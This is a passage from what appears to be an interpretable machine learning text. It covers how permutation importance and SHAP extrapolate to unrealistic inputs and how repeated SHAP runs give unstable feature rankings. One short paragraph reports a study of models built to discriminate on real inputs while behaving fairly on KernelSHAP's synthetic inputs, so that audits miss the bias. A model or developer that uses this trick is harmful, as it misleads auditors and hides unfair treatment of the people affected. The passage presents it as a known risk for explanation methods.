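Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, has the same difficulty as marginal Shapley values. The analyst shuffles one column, runs the model on the altered records and measures how much the error rises. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends partly on the model's predictions for the pregnant men.

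Shuffling also produces many unrealistic records when the dependence is less extreme. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. In about 0.3% of real records, the difference between them is more than three standard deviations from its mean. After one column is shuffled, about 34% of records exceed that same limit.

Hooker and Mentch studied how a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, behaves in such regions. They generated 200 records of two features with a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome depended only on x₁. No records combined a large x₁ with a small x₂. For that combination, a tree averaged the outcomes of records from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Changing x₂ alone could therefore change the forest's prediction, so the irrelevant feature appeared important. Neural networks' predictions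 for such combinations varied widely from one trained network to another, which also inflated the importance scores.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, and they were among five features with a coefficient of 1. With 2,000 records and a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three features with that coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features correctly, because a linear fit extrapolates sensibly beyond the data. When all features were independent, the rankings from all three kinds of model agreed. The distortion therefore requires both a flexible model and dependent features.

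Dishonest developers can also exploit a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made these models look fair.

Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives: drawing new values that fit the other features, removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature and retraining. All of them need at least one more model, either of the outcome or of the dependence between features. They also measure leave-one-out importance, which is what a feature adds to the others, so correlated features lose importance. In a linear model of two normally distributed features with a correlation of ρ, each feature keeps 1 − ρ² of its permutation importance, or 19%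 when ρ is 0.9.

In the bicycle rental data, a random forest's standard permutation scores ranked temperature as important, but it was one of the less important features when the forest was retrained after shuffling. The retrained forest can use the "feels like" temperature instead, so the low score does not show that temperature hardly affects rentals. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features in pairs as well as individually, because a pair's joint contribution cannot be calculated from the individual scores.

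*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three further ways to reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One measures a model's reliance on a feature given the values of the others. Another uses "knockoffs", artificial features that preserve the correlations in the data but carry no extra information about the outcome. The third restricts the inputs used in accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up the effects of small changes to a feature.

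### When repeated runs disagree

An explanation can also vary by chance. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same SHAP method five times on the same predictions from the same models. Each run filled in missing features from a new sample of 100 records, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials.

For one rejected loan applicant, the first of five runs listed the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run listed savings, checking account status and credit history. No feature reached the top three in more than three runs. The model had put the probability of a bad credit risk at 94%, so an uncertain prediction did not cause the disagreement.

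This applicant was an extreme case. With FT-Transformer, a neural network, the leading feature differed between two runs in 4.4% of comparisons on the same credit dataset and 5.9% on a diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 9,000 test cases and ten features, it differed in 42.9%. KernelSHAP evaluated every subset of those ten features, so the disagreement came mainly from the choice of 100 records. The scores changed little, but many were small and close together, so slight changes were enough to reorder them.

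Hwang and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional values on 79 patients from the diabetes dataset, using two neural networks.

| Network | Shapley values | Leading feature differs between two runs | Patients whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs | Same top three in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Marginal | 7.1% | 11 | 73.8% |
| FT-Transformer | Conditional | 5.2% | 8 | 85.7% |
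| Standard network (MLP) | Marginal | 9.0% | 13 | 80.1% |
| Standard network (MLP) | Conditional | 5.8% | 10 | 82.2% |

The conditional values were somewhat more stable, but the methods differed by only three patients for each network. The comparison was also unequal, because the conditional method used all 313 training records and 1,000 random draws, while the marginal method used 100 records per run. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to conditioning.

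Larger samples reduce the disagreement between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs produced different top-three lists in 49% of comparisons when they used 100 records and in 19% when they used 1,600. On the diabetes dataset, using all the training records reduced the disagreement to almost zero.

Summarising the data by 100 typical points also made the runs agree, but on the wrong answer. Across models trained on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data. The summary had changed the distribution used to fill in missing features, and therefore what the explanations measured.

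Exact copies of a feature have identical conditional Shapley values, so their order in a ranking is due to chance, however precise the estimates are. Their marginal Shapley values may differ, but retraining the model can shift its weight from one copy to the other. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than new background samples did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. They did not test how much of this was due to correlated features.

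Forcing an explanation to be short can make the disagreement worse. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions of heart rhythm disorders from 278 features, allowing only ten non-zero scores. The leading feature differed between two runs in 34% to 38% of comparisons, and the top three differed in 78% to 84%. Two lists of ten for the same patient and model typically shared about five features. Much of this disagreement is probably sampling error, because the runs used only 1,024 subsets of the 278 features. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of each feature's rank over several runs and how often it reaches the top three.
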